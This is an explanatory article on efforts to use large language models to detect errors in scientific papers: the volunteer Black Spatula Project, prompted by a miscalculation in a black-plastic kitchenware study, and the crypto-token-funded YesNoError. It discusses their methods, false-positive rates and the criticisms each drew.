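# The Black Spatula Project: testing whether LLMs can catch errors in published scientific papers

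## The black plastic miscalculation and the first AI checks, late 2024

The Black Spatula Project is an open volunteer effort to find out how well large language models (LLMs) can detect errors in published scientific papers. LLMs are AI systems that are trained on text and answer written instructions. Steve Newman, a programmer who writes about AI, got the project started in December 2024. Its volunteers wanted to know how many errors LLMs can find, how serious the errors are, and which models and prompts (the instructions given to a model along with the paper) work best. The name comes from a study of flame retardants in black kitchenware that contained a simple arithmetic mistake, which the project describes on its page as an error "even an AI reviewer could catch".

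### What the study tested

Manufacturers add flame retardants to the plastic casings of televisions and computers. These chemicals serve no purpose in a spatula, but they can end up there when manufacturers make black household goods from recycled electronics. *From e-waste to living space* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024) examined whether black plastic products sold in the United States contained flame retardants, and whether the type of plastic predicted contamination. Megan Liu and Erika Schreder worked for Toxic-Free Future, a research and advocacy group in Seattle. Sicco Brandsma worked at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, which measured the chemicals. The journal *Chemosphere* published the paper online in September 2024.

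The team first screened 203 products for bromine, an element found in many flame retardants. The products included 109 kitchenware items, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Black kitchen utensils contain banned flame retardants, study finds*. Twenty products contained more than 50 parts per million of bromine. For only those twenty, chemists dissolved the plastic and identified the flame retardants by mass spectrometry.

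The paper's most quoted percentage applies only to those twenty products. The abstract reports flame retardants in 85% of "analyzed products", which Toxic-Free Future's summary gives as 17 out of 20. Some newspapers took the figure to mean 85% of everything collected. The Los Angeles Times article *Your black plastic kitchen utensils aren’t so toxic after all* reported "85% of 203 items", which would be about 173 products. Seventeen is about 8% of 203, and Toxic-Free Future wrote that most of the items it screened appeared free of the main class of chemicals it was looking for.

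The most contaminated item was about 2.3% flame retardant by weight. Fourteen products contained decaBDE (also called BDE-209) at between 5 and 1,200 times the European Union's limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned the compound in 2021.

### The missing zero

Besides measuring the concentration of BDE-209 in the plastic, Liu and colleagues estimated how much of it a person might take in each day by using a contaminated utensil. They used a formula from a 2018 study in which the environmental chemist Stuart Harrad and colleagues put black plastic in hot oil and measured what came out. Their estimate was 34,700 nanograms (billionths of a gram) a day.

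They compared this with the EPA's reference dose, a daily amount that the agency considers unlikely to carry any health risk. For BDE-209 it is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For an adult of 60 kilograms the sum is

7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms per day.

The paper gave the reference dose as 42,000 instead of 420,000, so an intake of 34,700 appeared to be 83% of the reference dose rather than 8.3%. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) confirmed each of these inputs in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* and changed the sentence that depended on them. The original said that the intake "would approach" the reference dose, and the corrected version says it is "an order of magnitude lower".

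So the paper never claimed that anyone would exceed the reference dose, though several reports say it did. *Journal de-listed after FR polemic*, from the flame-retardant industry group pinfa, describes the original estimate as higher than the reference dose. Popular Science's *Recent panic over black plastic started with a math error* says the authors warned of as much as 12 times the recommended limit. That figure looks like the true ratio inverted, since the correct reference dose of 420,000 is about 12 times the estimated intake of 34,700. The abstract may have added to the confusion by saying that the estimated intake exceeded other researchers' estimates of intake from dust and diet.

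The units made the mistake easier to make. The EPA document gives the dose as 0.007 milligrams and the paper gives it as 7,000 nanograms, units that the biostatistician Thomas Lumley calls "terrible" in *Black spatulas* (Lumley (2025)). He pointed out that both could have said 7 micrograms, which would have reduced the calculation to 7 times 60. Lumley also explained how the 7-microgram reference dose was set. Toxicologists took the highest dose in a mouse experiment, which had done the mice no visible harm, and divided it by 300: by 10 in case humans are more sensitive than mice, by 10 again in case some humans are more sensitive than others, and by 3 because long exposure might matter more than short. The reference dose is therefore well below any dose known to hurt a mouse, and reaching 83% of it would not have meant poisoning. One sentence in Lumley's post mistakenly puts the reference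 dose at 300 times the mouse dose instead of one three-hundredth of it, and a reader questioned the arithmetic in the comments.

Joe Schwarcz, a chemist who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, is usually credited with discovering the error. He made the faulty multiplication public on 6 December 2024 in McGill's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* According to Toxic-Free Future's *Update study correction does not impact conclusion* (2025), other scientists had already alerted the study's authors, who sent the journal a correction on 26 November, and the journal published it on 15 December. The statistician Andrew Gelman traced the press coverage in *How did the press do on that black spatula story* (2024) and found that many fewer outlets reported the error than had reported the scare.

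In a second correction in July 2025, *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) said that they had misread the 2018 formula, and they cut the estimated intake from 34,700 to 7,900 nanograms a day. The lower figure is still a bad-case estimate, because it is based on only the four kitchen utensils, out of nine analysed, in which the laboratory could measure BDE-209 and which might plausibly touch hot oil.

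| Version | Estimated intake (ng/day) | Reference dose for a 60 kg adult (ng/day) | Intake as a share of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, September 2024 | 34,700 | 42,000 | 83% |
| First correction, December 2024 | 34,700 | 420,000 | 8.3% |
| Second correction, July 2025 | 7,900 | 420,000 | 1.9% |

The difference between the two mistakes matters for automated checking. Anyone with the paper and a calculator could find the first, but finding the second required opening another paper and working out what its formula meant.

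### Did the error matter?

The authors maintained after both corrections that their conclusions stood. They argued that the study was meant to find out whether flame retardants from electronics were turning up in household goods, that it showed they were, and that the exposure figure was an illustration. Toxic-Free Future noted that neither the abstract nor the conclusion compared exposure with the reference dose.

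That is true of the comparison, but the abstract included the figure of 34,700, and the second correction cut it by more than three quarters. Gelman wondered why the authors had included the number if it made no difference, and whether they would have called a tenfold error harmless if it had weakened their case.

Chemists outside the study mostly accepted its finding of contamination but agreed with its critics about the risk. In Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*, Harrad called the rest of the findings "perfectly plausible". Andrew Turner, a biogeochemist at the University of Plymouth, thought the products were less harmful under EPA guidance than the paper had first implied, but added that small amounts over a long period might still do harm. Schwarcz would not have thrown a utensil away, but thought that utensils should not contain flame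 retardants. The epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz objected to the hot-oil experiment behind the estimate, saying in WHYY's *How does electronic waste end up in black plastic kitchen utensils?* that nobody leaves a spatula in hot oil for 15 minutes.

### What peer review and older software could catch

*Chemosphere* is a peer-reviewed journal, and Hackaday's *Human civilization and the black plastic kitchen utensils panic* (2024) suggests that reporters probably assumed the reviewers had caught any major mistakes. But reviewers often miss them. In controlled studies, experts have overlooked major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance. Reviewers with limited time tend to check whether the methods are sound and the conclusions follow, and rarely redo a multiplication in a passage of discussion.

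Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, dropped the journal *Chemosphere* from it on 16 December 2024, the day after the first correction appeared. The utensil paper is unlikely to have been the cause, although pinfa blamed it, because the journal's problems began months before the correction. Retraction Watch reported 60 expressions of concern since April and an announcement in June about manipulated peer review, according to a commenter who quoted its report under Gelman's post.

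Software for catching numerical errors existed long before chatbots. The best known example is probably GRIM, a test that Nick Brown and James Heathers devised for psychology papers. It relies on the fact that an average of whole numbers can take only certain values. If 20 people rate a film on a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings must add up to a whole number, but a reported mean of 3.47 would require a total of 69.4. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so the mean, the number of people or the description of the scale must be wrong. For means reported to two decimal places, the test stops working once the sample reaches about 100, because every reported mean is then possible. Another program, statcheck, recalculates p-values (the usual measure of statistical significance) from the test results printed beside them.

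Both tools are reliable because they are narrow. Neither would have caught the missing zero, because the error was in a dose multiplied by a body weight in running prose, not in an average of whole numbers or a p-value. A program has to interpret the sentence before it can check the multiplication, which gives LLMs an advantage. Conference organisers were already trying LLMs on simpler checks. In 2024, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, offered authors an optional LLM assistant that compared their submissions with the conference's standards and showed the results only to them (NeurIPS, 2024).

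### The first chatbot tests

OpenAI's o1 attracted the most attention of any model in December 2024. It was an early reasoning model, an LLM trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reports that users of the preview version could wait 30 or 60 seconds while it worked through those steps. Checking a paper's arithmetic is a natural use for such a model because it involves many small steps, any of which may be wrong.

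Before the utensil story broke, Abhishaike Mahajan had run o1-preview on 59 NeurIPS papers to look for mistakes. Nobody had a list of the errors in those papers, so a person had to judge whether each mistake the model reported was real. Researchers later took the same approach with stronger models. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that looked for objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas and calculations, and counted an average of 3.8 per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025.

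The utensil paper was a much simpler test. Nick Gibb, Ethan Mollick (a Wharton School professor who writes about AI) and others gave it to chatbots with a one-line instruction to check the mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #95*, an issue of his weekly digest of AI news, that o1 found the error on the first attempt, while Anthropic's Claude took "a little extra prompting". Some attempts with the one-line prompt failed. Mollick asked whether checks like this should become standard procedure. Mowshowitz thought they obviously should, and that a review process that never put a paper through at least one such model was not doing its job.

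The demonstration is weak evidence that an LLM can find errors in unfamiliar papers. Everyone who ran it knew that the paper contained an error and roughly where to look, so they could keep prompting Claude until it gave the right answer and ignore anything else wrong in its reply. With an unfamiliar paper, they would not know when to stop prompting. Mowshowitz made much the same point, writing that extra prompting "in practice doesn't work here". The test also did not check for false positives, so a chatbot that reported a multiplication error in every paper would have passed.

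A proper test has to measure recall, the false-positive rate and precision. Recall is the share of real errors that the tool finds, and one success on one paper gives almost no information about it. A flag is a model's unverified report of an error. A flag that turns out to be wrong is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound papers that receive one. The utensil test included no sound papers, so it couldn't measure that rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of papers that contain an error of the kind sought.

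A hypothetical example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, a base rate of 2%. A tool with 90% recall flags 18 of those 20. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 980 sound papers, it adds 98 false positives. Its precision is then 18 out of 116, or about 16%, which means about five false alarms for every real error. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% would raise precision to about 64% without changing recall.

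In December 2024, nobody knew any of these quantities for o1. Measuring them required papers that nobody had chosen for their errors, and Newman suggested picking 1,000 at random.

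## The volunteers' methods, findings and false positives, from December 2024

On his blog, Newman proposed running 1,000 papers through a model, and within five days about 250 people had joined the project. Scalene (2025), a newsletter about peer review, reported 292 members in the WhatsApp group and 266 on the chat service Discord by 12 January, though many people presumably belonged to both. All of them were volunteers, and most of this happened over the Christmas holidays.

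The Black Spatula Project's page adds a fourth question, how AI can improve scientific integrity, to the three about how many errors LLMs can find, how serious they are and which models and prompts work best. A random sample of 1,000 papers is awkward to start with because, as with Mahajan's NeurIPS papers, there is no list of errors to check the flags against. The volunteers therefore began by looking for papers with known errors.

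### Papers with known errors

The volunteers' main source was WithdrarXiv, a dataset of more than 14,000 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review. It runs to September 2024 and includes each author's comment explaining the withdrawal. Its creators sorted the reasons into ten categories, from critical errors to policy violations, so volunteers could pick out the papers with mistakes.

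The withdrawal comment is a partial answer key. If an author withdrew a paper because the proof of a lemma fails, and the model flags that lemma, the flag is correct. If the model flags something else, the paper may have a second error that the author never mentioned, or the model may be wrong, and only someone who understands the paper can tell which. Withdrawn papers are thus much better for measuring recall than precision. They are also an unusual sample, because somebody noticed their errors and the author thought those errors bad enough to withdraw the paper.

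Authors' early drafts were another possible source. An author who caught a mistake before publication has both a flawed and a corrected version of the paper. A good checker should flag the mistake in the first version but not the corrected passage in the second, so each pair tests both recall and false positives. However, authors may not want to share their flawed drafts.

A reader of Newman's blog proposed deliberately adding errors to an existing paper to test whether the model detects them. One could change a number in a calculation, turn 10 centimetres into 10 metres, swap the axis labels on a graph, or replace "increasing" with "decreasing" in a conclusion. The reader also suggested making the errors range from obvious to subtle, and putting several into one paper to see whether the model stops after finding the first.

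Testers who plant errors know exactly where each error is and what kind it is, which they don't with withdrawn papers. Test cases are also easy to produce this way. But the results may not carry over to real papers. A planted error tends to contradict the text around it, because the rest of the paper still reflects the correct value. When an author makes a real mistake early on, later calculations often build on it, so the paper stays consistent. A model could therefore catch planted errors by spotting contradictions and still miss real ones that carry through the paper. The original paper may also contain errors, so counting every other flag as false could understate the model's precision.

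### Getting a paper into a model

Some false positives come from extracting a paper's text rather than from the model's reasoning. Most papers circulate as PDFs, which record where each character sits on the page but often little about what the characters mean together. Extraction software can lose a superscript, so that 10⁵ becomes 105, or run the columns of a table together. The model then finds an arithmetic error that exists only in the converted file.

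The project advised using LaTeX sources where possible. Mathematicians and physicists write most of their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that represents formulas as plain text. arXiv provides many of these source files, although a single paper may be split across several. For other papers, one volunteer recommended Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence, an optical character recognition (OCR) service that reads the page as an image. Another recommended Grobid, a program that extracts text while keeping each citation linked to its reference, but warned against using it for mathematics, tables or figures.

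The best way to extract a paper's text depended on the field and the type of error sought. Grobid suits citation checks but would have been a poor choice for a paper full of equations. Papers in medicine and toxicology, where an error can reach the public fastest, are mostly published as PDFs.

The volunteers listed six types of error:

- mathematical and numerical errors, such as inconsistent data and faulty calculations;
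- problems of method, including methods that the paper applies inconsistently;
- errors of writing and logic, such as conclusions that the results do not support;
- figures and tables that carry wrong labels or disagree with the text;
- citation errors, both invalid and missing;
- minor problems such as typos, grammar and wrong table numbers.

These errors differ greatly in how easy it is to settle a dispute about them. A person with a calculator can check a multiplication, but two competent scientists may disagree for years about whether a conclusion goes beyond its data. The last type also makes any simple count of errors meaningless. Almost every long paper has a typo, so the share of papers "with errors" approaches 100% if typos count and may be a few percent if only invalid conclusions do. In effect, the project has to decide which errors are serious before it can ask how many there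 are.

Volunteers could check papers with any model. The page lists ChatGPT, o1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as suggestions. Volunteers saved their prompts and the models' answers in shared spreadsheets, one for the WithdrarXiv papers and another for draft prompts. People with expertise in a field could sign up on a third sheet to help verify flags.

This was a sensible way to get hundreds of strangers working within days, but it was poorly suited to finding out which model is best. If one volunteer tries o1 on a withdrawn algebra paper and another tries Claude on a nutrition study with a different prompt, the difference in their results could come from the model, the prompt, the paper or the file conversion. A fair comparison needs the same papers, prepared in the same way, for every model. A commenter who had tested an existing AI review tool told Newman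 that such systems become predictable when prompted to be thorough, and often bring in irrelevant points that border on invention when prompted to be creative.

### What the volunteers found

Few results reached the public. Newman's follow-up post, five days after the project began, described a paper on dengue fever whose case groups were wrong. Such an error is potentially more serious than the missing zero in the utensil paper, because a study that compares groups of patients depends on having the right patients in each group. It is also a different kind of error, because noticing it takes some understanding of how the study sorted its cases. This single example doesn't show how many flags the volunteers had to discard to find it.

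By early 2025 the project had analysed about 500 papers, according to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, which summarises reporting by Nature. Each analysis cost between 15 cents and several dollars, depending on the paper's length and the sequence of prompts. At those prices, analysing Newman's 1,000 papers would have cost between $150 and a few thousand dollars, which a volunteer group could afford.

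Newman told Nature that finding people qualified to check the flags was the project's biggest bottleneck. If a specialist needs an hour for each flag, 120 flags take three working weeks, and each flag needs a specialist from the right field. In a benchmark of policy research, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the lowest price at which a model could catch half the errors fell by a factor of roughly 90 in a year. Cheaper scanning doesn't ease the shortage of experts, and it gives them more flags to check.

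The volunteers do not appear to have published final results. In May 2026 the project's page listed no findings, still recommended models from late 2024 and still invited readers to a "currently very active WhatsApp group". It is unclear when the work stopped, and the last progress figures are from early 2025. heise online gives the number of papers analysed but not the number of confirmed errors, a breakdown by seriousness or a ranking of models, so the project itself did not publicly answer its first three questions.

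### How false positives swamp real errors

Newman recognized early on that false positives could make the project fail, and used a hypothetical example to explain why. In it, a tool scans 1,000 papers, 50 of them flawed. Its recall is 50%, so it catches 25 of the flawed papers. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound papers, a false-positive rate of 10%. The experts therefore receive 120 flags, of which 95 (79%) are wrong.

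A more cautious tool might have only 30% recall but a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would catch 15 flawed papers and wrongly flag about one sound paper, so about 1 flag in 16 would be wrong. It would miss ten errors that the other tool would catch, but the experts would read 16 flags instead of 120.

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, is

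precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When errors are rare, (1 − *b*) is close to 1 and *b* is small, so changing *f* has a much larger effect than changing *r* by the same number of percentage points. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the first reasoning models caught around 30% of errors, and that the best model reached 99% in July 2026. Even with 99% recall, two in three flags in Newman's first example would still be wrong if the false-positive rate stayed at 10%.

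heise online, again citing Nature, puts the project's own rate of false alarms at around ten percent. That sounds like Newman's first tool, but heise online does not say ten percent of what. If the tool wrongly flagged 10% of sound papers, then under Newman's other assumptions 79% of its flags were wrong. If 10% of its flags were wrong, then 25 real errors came with only about three false alarms, and the false-positive rate was about 0.3%.

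| Tool, applied to 50 flawed and 950 sound papers | Real errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% recall, flags 10% of sound papers | 25 | 95 | 79% |
| 30% recall, flags 0.1% of sound papers | 15 | about 1 | 6% |
| 99% recall, flags 10% of sound papers | about 50 | 95 | 66% |
| 50% recall, 10% of flags wrong | 25 | about 3 | 10% |

The project's page gives no figure that would show which reading is correct. The second seems more likely, because heise online says the volunteers tested prompts on papers with proven errors, and working out a false-positive rate requires sound papers. This is an inference, and the volunteers also ran other papers.

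Even the favourable reading would not justify much confidence in a mass scan, since precision measured on flawed papers doesn't carry over to ordinary papers, which contain fewer errors. Suppose a tool with 50% recall scans 1,000 papers that each contain one known error. It finds 500 errors, and if 10% of its flags are wrong, it also raises about 56 false alarms. Now suppose it scans 1,000 ordinary papers, of which 5% contain an error, with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms per paper. It finds 25 errors and again raises about 56 false alarms, so 69% of its flags are wrong.

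### Checking drafts or scanning the literature

Authors could use the volunteers' tools to check their drafts, and outsiders could use them to check published work. Scalene pointed out in January 2025 that the approach would work on unpublished papers as well as published ones. False positives are a much smaller problem for authors, who can often dismiss a bad flag in minutes without anyone else seeing it. Drafts probably also contain more errors than published papers. If 20% of drafts were flawed, 100 of the 180 flags from Newman's first tool would be correct, which is tolerable for a private check.

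In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI over several months to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of mathematics. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in a 2023 paper of his own. He had long wondered about a calculation in its last section, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol identified an error in the proof of one theorem. Five out of five is a small sample, compatible with a true precision anywhere above about 55%, and he does not know what the AI missed. But he had the expertise to check the results himself, so he did not have to wait for expert checkers as the volunteers did.

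*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) argues for building such checks into the publication process. In a test on 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science, a single pass by a current Gemini model caught more than half the errors. The paper infers that arXiv could have caught these errors before submission by running the same check on everything it received. But all 26 papers contained errors, so the test measured recall and doesn't show how many sound papers would have been wrongly flagged.

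Checking drafts doesn't correct papers already in print. Castillo-Ramirez writes that mathematicians are used to finding mistakes in published work but seldom correct them publicly, so the corrections are passed on only as folklore among specialists. Students and outsiders who rely on the papers never hear of them. This is the best argument for scanning the existing literature, and it is stronger in fields where doctors or regulators act on the results.

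A public list of flagged papers can harm scientists whose work is sound, because it attaches an accusation to a named person and readers may remember the accusation after someone has refuted it. Under the assumptions of Newman's first example, a list made without expert review would wrongly flag 95 papers and correctly flag 25.

As a compromise, Newman suggested that the project give authors the tool and announce that in six months it would begin publishing a report card on every new paper. Authors would then have a reason to use the tool, because checking their work first could spare them embarrassment. A reader objected that this was fine if authors act in good faith, but disastrous if the aim was to catch fraud. The reader was invoking Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A fraudster with the tool could adjust invented data until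 the flags disappeared.

Newman agreed about fraud. He replied that Goodhart's law is a problem when there is a gap between what a test measures and what people care about, and he thought the gap was small for most of the errors under discussion. An author who keeps revising until the mathematics is right, or until each cited source supports the claim, has improved the paper. Newman conceded that an obvious mathematical error is a useful warning that a paper may contain subtler ones, and that authors who fix only the obvious errors would remove the warning, but he thought the benefits outweighed this loss.

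His reply holds for a tool that is nearly always right. A less reliable tool will sometimes flag mathematics that is correct. An author facing a public report card then has a reason to rewrite a correct passage until the tool stops flagging it, and a cautious author may well do so rather than dispute the result.

A mass scan in November 2026 raised the same dispute with a much stronger model. Casey Handmer announced on X that a project using Claude Opus 5.5 had audited 50,000 astrophysics papers and found 872 major errors. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) pointed out that the scan had screened most of those papers only for things like plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and had found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, or about 1.3 per paper, and 200 of those papers were chosen because they were the most cited.

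Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a 2015 paper's claim that its simulations matched observations of how galaxies' chemical composition changes over time. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and did not consider it an error. He added that the proposed correction relied on a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had no obvious motive to protect the paper, since he co-wrote one of the studies criticising the claim.

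A handful of flags is too few to estimate the precision of the whole list, and some of the 872 may well be real errors. But Handmer published the count before experts had checked the flags, and Durrett complained that scientists were now spending their time correcting the AI's errors.

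## YesNoError, the separate effort funded by a crypto token

While the volunteers were collecting withdrawn papers, an entrepreneur named Matt Schlicht was building YesNoError, a similar checker funded by a cryptocurrency token. It launched in December 2024 together with the token, YNE, and Schlicht intended it to check every scientific paper ever published.

Schlicht already ran Octane AI, which helps online shops recommend products. In a 2025 podcast interview, ChainStories' *How I built a multi million dollar startup in 24 hours*, he traced the idea to a conversation on X between Mollick and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They had discussed how quickly o1 found the error in the utensil paper and wondered what would happen if someone tried the same on 1,000 papers. Schlicht saw no reason to stop at 1,000 when more than 90 million papers existed, and he built a prototype within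 24 hours.

Mowshowitz credits Newman with suggesting 1,000 papers, but Schlicht's account doesn't mention Newman. The idea may well have reached Schlicht second-hand. There is no evidence that the two groups worked together or shared data.

Scientists found the miscalculation in the utensil study before anyone tested chatbots on it. The crypto journalist Olatunji, in *yesnoerror’s YNE Token Surges Over 80% Following Reid Hoffman’s Endorsement*, instead credits an OpenAI model with the discovery.

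### How the token was supposed to work

A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. YNE runs on the Solana blockchain, and CoinDesk's *yesnoerror* gives its launch date as 19 December 2024 and its supply as about one billion. Schlicht issued it about five minutes before he announced the project, using Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token by filling in a form. He later said he had picked the easiest option and would do it differently another time.

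Schlicht said that people traded $150 million worth of YNE on the first day and that more than 9,000 people held it. The podcast's notes say he "raised" this sum, which is misleading because trading volume counts every sale, including resales of the same token, and the money goes to the seller. Schlicht did not say how much of the money reached the project, which also had backing from the venture fund Boost VC.

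He justified the token by arguing that checking papers is a public good. Each analysis costs money, and he thought no business would pay to audit the whole literature because it would earn nothing from it. People who wanted the service could buy the token instead, and its price would reflect how many of them there were. But the price also moved for reasons unrelated to the checker. Olatunji reports that it rose more than 80% after Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, praised the project in early 2025.

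Schlicht said the team was working out uses for the token "retroactively". Holders would be able to spend it to have a particular paper checked, and to vote on which topics, such as microplastics or long COVID, the system should cover first. CoinMarketCap's *What is yesnoerror (YNE)?* (2025), a summary written by the site's own AI, adds that the project would use part of its revenue to buy tokens and destroy them. That would reduce the supply and so tend to support the price.

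### The pipeline

Schlicht's first version checked new papers from arXiv for mathematical errors and a few other problems. It read only the text of each paper's web version, so it couldn't check graphs or diagrams. The second version drew on more sources, used a vision model to describe the images, and extracted formulas more carefully.

YesNoError never released its code, so only the outline of its design is known. According to heise online, YesNoError says it runs several o1-based agents on a paper in parallel, each trained to find one type of error, and a language model merges their findings into one report. CoinMarketCap names two of these agents, Math Checker and Logic Checker, and says the project made its training data by inserting known errors into real studies. If so, the system may be better at catching planted errors than real ones.

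Giving each agent a narrow task probably helps it focus, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. If six agents each wrongly flag 1% of sound papers, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they wrongly flag nearly 6%. The model that merges their reports can lower this rate only if it also rejects bad findings.

To save money, Schlicht's team experimented with having a cheap model screen every paper and pass only the suspicious ones to an expensive model. But errors that the cheap model misses never reach the expensive one. If the cheap model catches 60% of errors and the expensive one confirms 80% of those, the system finds 48%.

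### What it flagged

YesNoError produced far more output than the volunteers. heise online reports that the project analysed more than 37,000 papers in its first two months. A copy of its dashboard, yesnoerror's *Eliminate errors in scientific papers*, has entries from February 2025 and a total of 40,318 papers. The copy is hosted at a developer's address rather than on the project's own site, so its figures warrant some caution, but the total is consistent with heise online's figure.

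According to the dashboard, the system flagged 1,333 papers, or 3.3% of those processed, and found 3,544 issues in them. It divides the flags among six checks.

| Check | Papers flagged | Share of flagged papers | Share of all papers processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,256 | 94.2% | 3.1% |
| Discrepancies | 532 | 39.9% | 1.3% |
| Methodology | 389 | 29.2% | 1.0% |
| Interpretation | 241 | 18.1% | 0.6% |
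| Mathematics | 180 | 13.5% | 0.4% |
| Figures | 17 | 1.3% | 0.04% |

The six counts add up to 2,615 rather than 3,544, possibly because they count papers, and one paper can have several issues of the same type. It is less clear why the dashboard's list of sources adds up to 43,692 papers, about 3,400 more than the system had processed, though some of the extra papers may have been waiting in the queue.

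Writing problems dominate the list, and many were trivial. One flagged paper reports that Exendin-4, a compound related to some diabetes drugs, makes fat cells produce more of a hormone that improves the response to insulin. The system found nothing wrong with the paper's mathematics, methods, interpretation or figures. It flagged the paper for misspelling the compound's name twice, once as "Exendien-4". The analysis cost 27 cents. Finding the misspelling might help a copy editor, but it doesn't affect any of the paper's results.

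The dashboard shows four other papers in full, one of which is also flagged only for spelling. Another, on sweeteners in diet drinks, is flagged for stray LaTeX code around a brand name, which probably came from file conversion, not the authors. The most useful flag concerns a study in which mice received bacteria engineered to produce a hormone. According to the flag, no group of mice received the same bacteria without the added gene, so the study could not show that the hormone caused the improvement. If that is right, it is the kind of problem a peer reviewer should raise.

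The count of writing errors is also suspiciously low, given how common typos are. The system either missed most of them or applied a threshold not explained on the dashboard. Either way, the 3.3% is a poor measure of how many papers contain errors.

### Who checked the flags

The first version flagged mathematical errors in just over 100 of almost 10,000 papers, and Schlicht emailed the authors to ask whether the errors were real. He said that 90% replied and that almost all of them confirmed the error and thanked him. He described one false positive, in which the system flagged a paper for an error that the paper was pointing out in someone else's work.

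Asking authors is a good method, since they know the work and have little reason to admit to a mistake they did not make. But Schlicht did not list the papers or the replies, so nobody else can tell how serious the errors were. He also said that authors had fixed their papers but did not identify any of the corrections.

An outside check gave a much worse result. Nick Brown, a scientific integrity researcher at Linnaeus University and co-inventor of the GRIM test, looked at 40 papers that YesNoError had flagged and found 14 false positives. One type of false positive was a report that a figure was missing when the paper included it. Brown told Nature that most of the problems the system found seemed to be about writing, and that many of those flags were also wrong.

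Brown's sample suggests a precision of about 65%. With only 40 papers, the true figure could plausibly be from 50% to 78%, even if the sample was random. Brown's result may not conflict with Schlicht's, because Schlicht asked about mathematical errors and Brown looked at flags of every type. If Brown's proportion held for all 1,333 flagged papers, about 470 would be false positives. That is only about 1% of the papers processed, far below the 10% in Newman's first example, but a third of the flags would still be wrong.

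YesNoError announced a partnership with ResearchHub to verify the errors it flags on a larger scale. Under the plan, a person with a PhD would check each one. ResearchHub is a platform backed by Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, and it rewards people in its own cryptocurrency for reviewing papers and other research work. Koury and Brian, who work for ResearchHub's foundation, argue that paying reviewers and adding AI systems would relieve an overburdened pool of reviewers.

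This directly addressed the shortage of experts that held up Newman's volunteers. At an hour per paper, checking the 1,333 flagged papers would have taken one person 33 weeks of full-time work, much of it spent on spelling. *YesNoError Enters Public Beta To Audit And Analyze AI Research Papers* (2025) describes rewards in YNE for people who verify or correct the system's findings. The token's value depends partly on the system's reputation for finding errors, so checkers who own it have a reason to confirm doubtful flags. Payment in ResearchHub's currency would weaken that incentive. Neither organisation appears to have published how many flags the reviewers confirmed.

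### Objections to the flags and the votes

YesNoError listed flagged papers on its website before anyone had checked most of them. Brown predicted that this would create "huge amounts of work for no obvious benefit", because scientists would have to respond to wrong or trivial complaints. He also noted that both projects mostly examined preprints, which are posted before peer review, and that reviewers would normally catch many of the typos later. At least 58% of YesNoError's papers came from preprint servers, according to the dashboard's list of sources.

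Schlicht said the project was not meant as a "gotcha" to scientists. He hoped authors would run their papers through it before publishing, and that journalists would do the same before reporting on papers. He also planned to publish the full method after 100,000 or a million papers had been checked, so that others could try to repeat it. These would have been real improvements, but the list was already public, and a verification system that might come later did not help the scientists on it.

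The evolutionary biologist Carl Bergstrom, who studies misinformation, called the tool "unvetted and a total black box" and was incredulous that holders of a cryptocurrency would choose which papers it examined. Buying more tokens does not make someone a better judge of which research needs checking. A company could buy votes to have its critics' papers checked first, or to steer checks away from its own.

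Such a vote could mislead people even if every flag were correct. Suppose two rival groups of scientists have each published 1,000 papers, 3% of which contain an error. If token holders vote to check only the first group's papers, a perfect tool will find 30 flawed papers from that group and none from the second. Readers of the list will probably conclude that the first group does worse work. Votes also get cheaper as the token loses value.

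Schlicht answered that the system would eventually process everything, so token holders would decide only the order. He also said that speculation must not influence the results. His first point depends on the system finishing, because if it covers only a tiny fraction of the literature, choosing the order amounts to choosing which papers get checked. At the pace of its first two months, it would have needed about 400 years to get through 90 million papers. Olatunji reports that the team had built a system able to review 100,000 papers a day, which would cut this to two and a half years, but there is no sign that it ever ran at that rate for long.

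YesNoError did not need a token to fund the work done so far. Its dashboard lists an average cost of 30 cents per paper, so all 40,318 analyses cost about $12,000, which a small grant could have covered. Analyzing the full 90 million papers at the same price would have cost about $27 million, and Schlicht's argument about public goods is stronger at that scale.

### How the two efforts compared

| | Black Spatula Project | YesNoError |
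|---|---|---|
| Openness | Public code and discussion, few published findings | Private code, public list of flags |
| Funding | Volunteers' time | YNE token and venture capital |
| Papers analysed by early 2025 | About 500 | About 40,000 |
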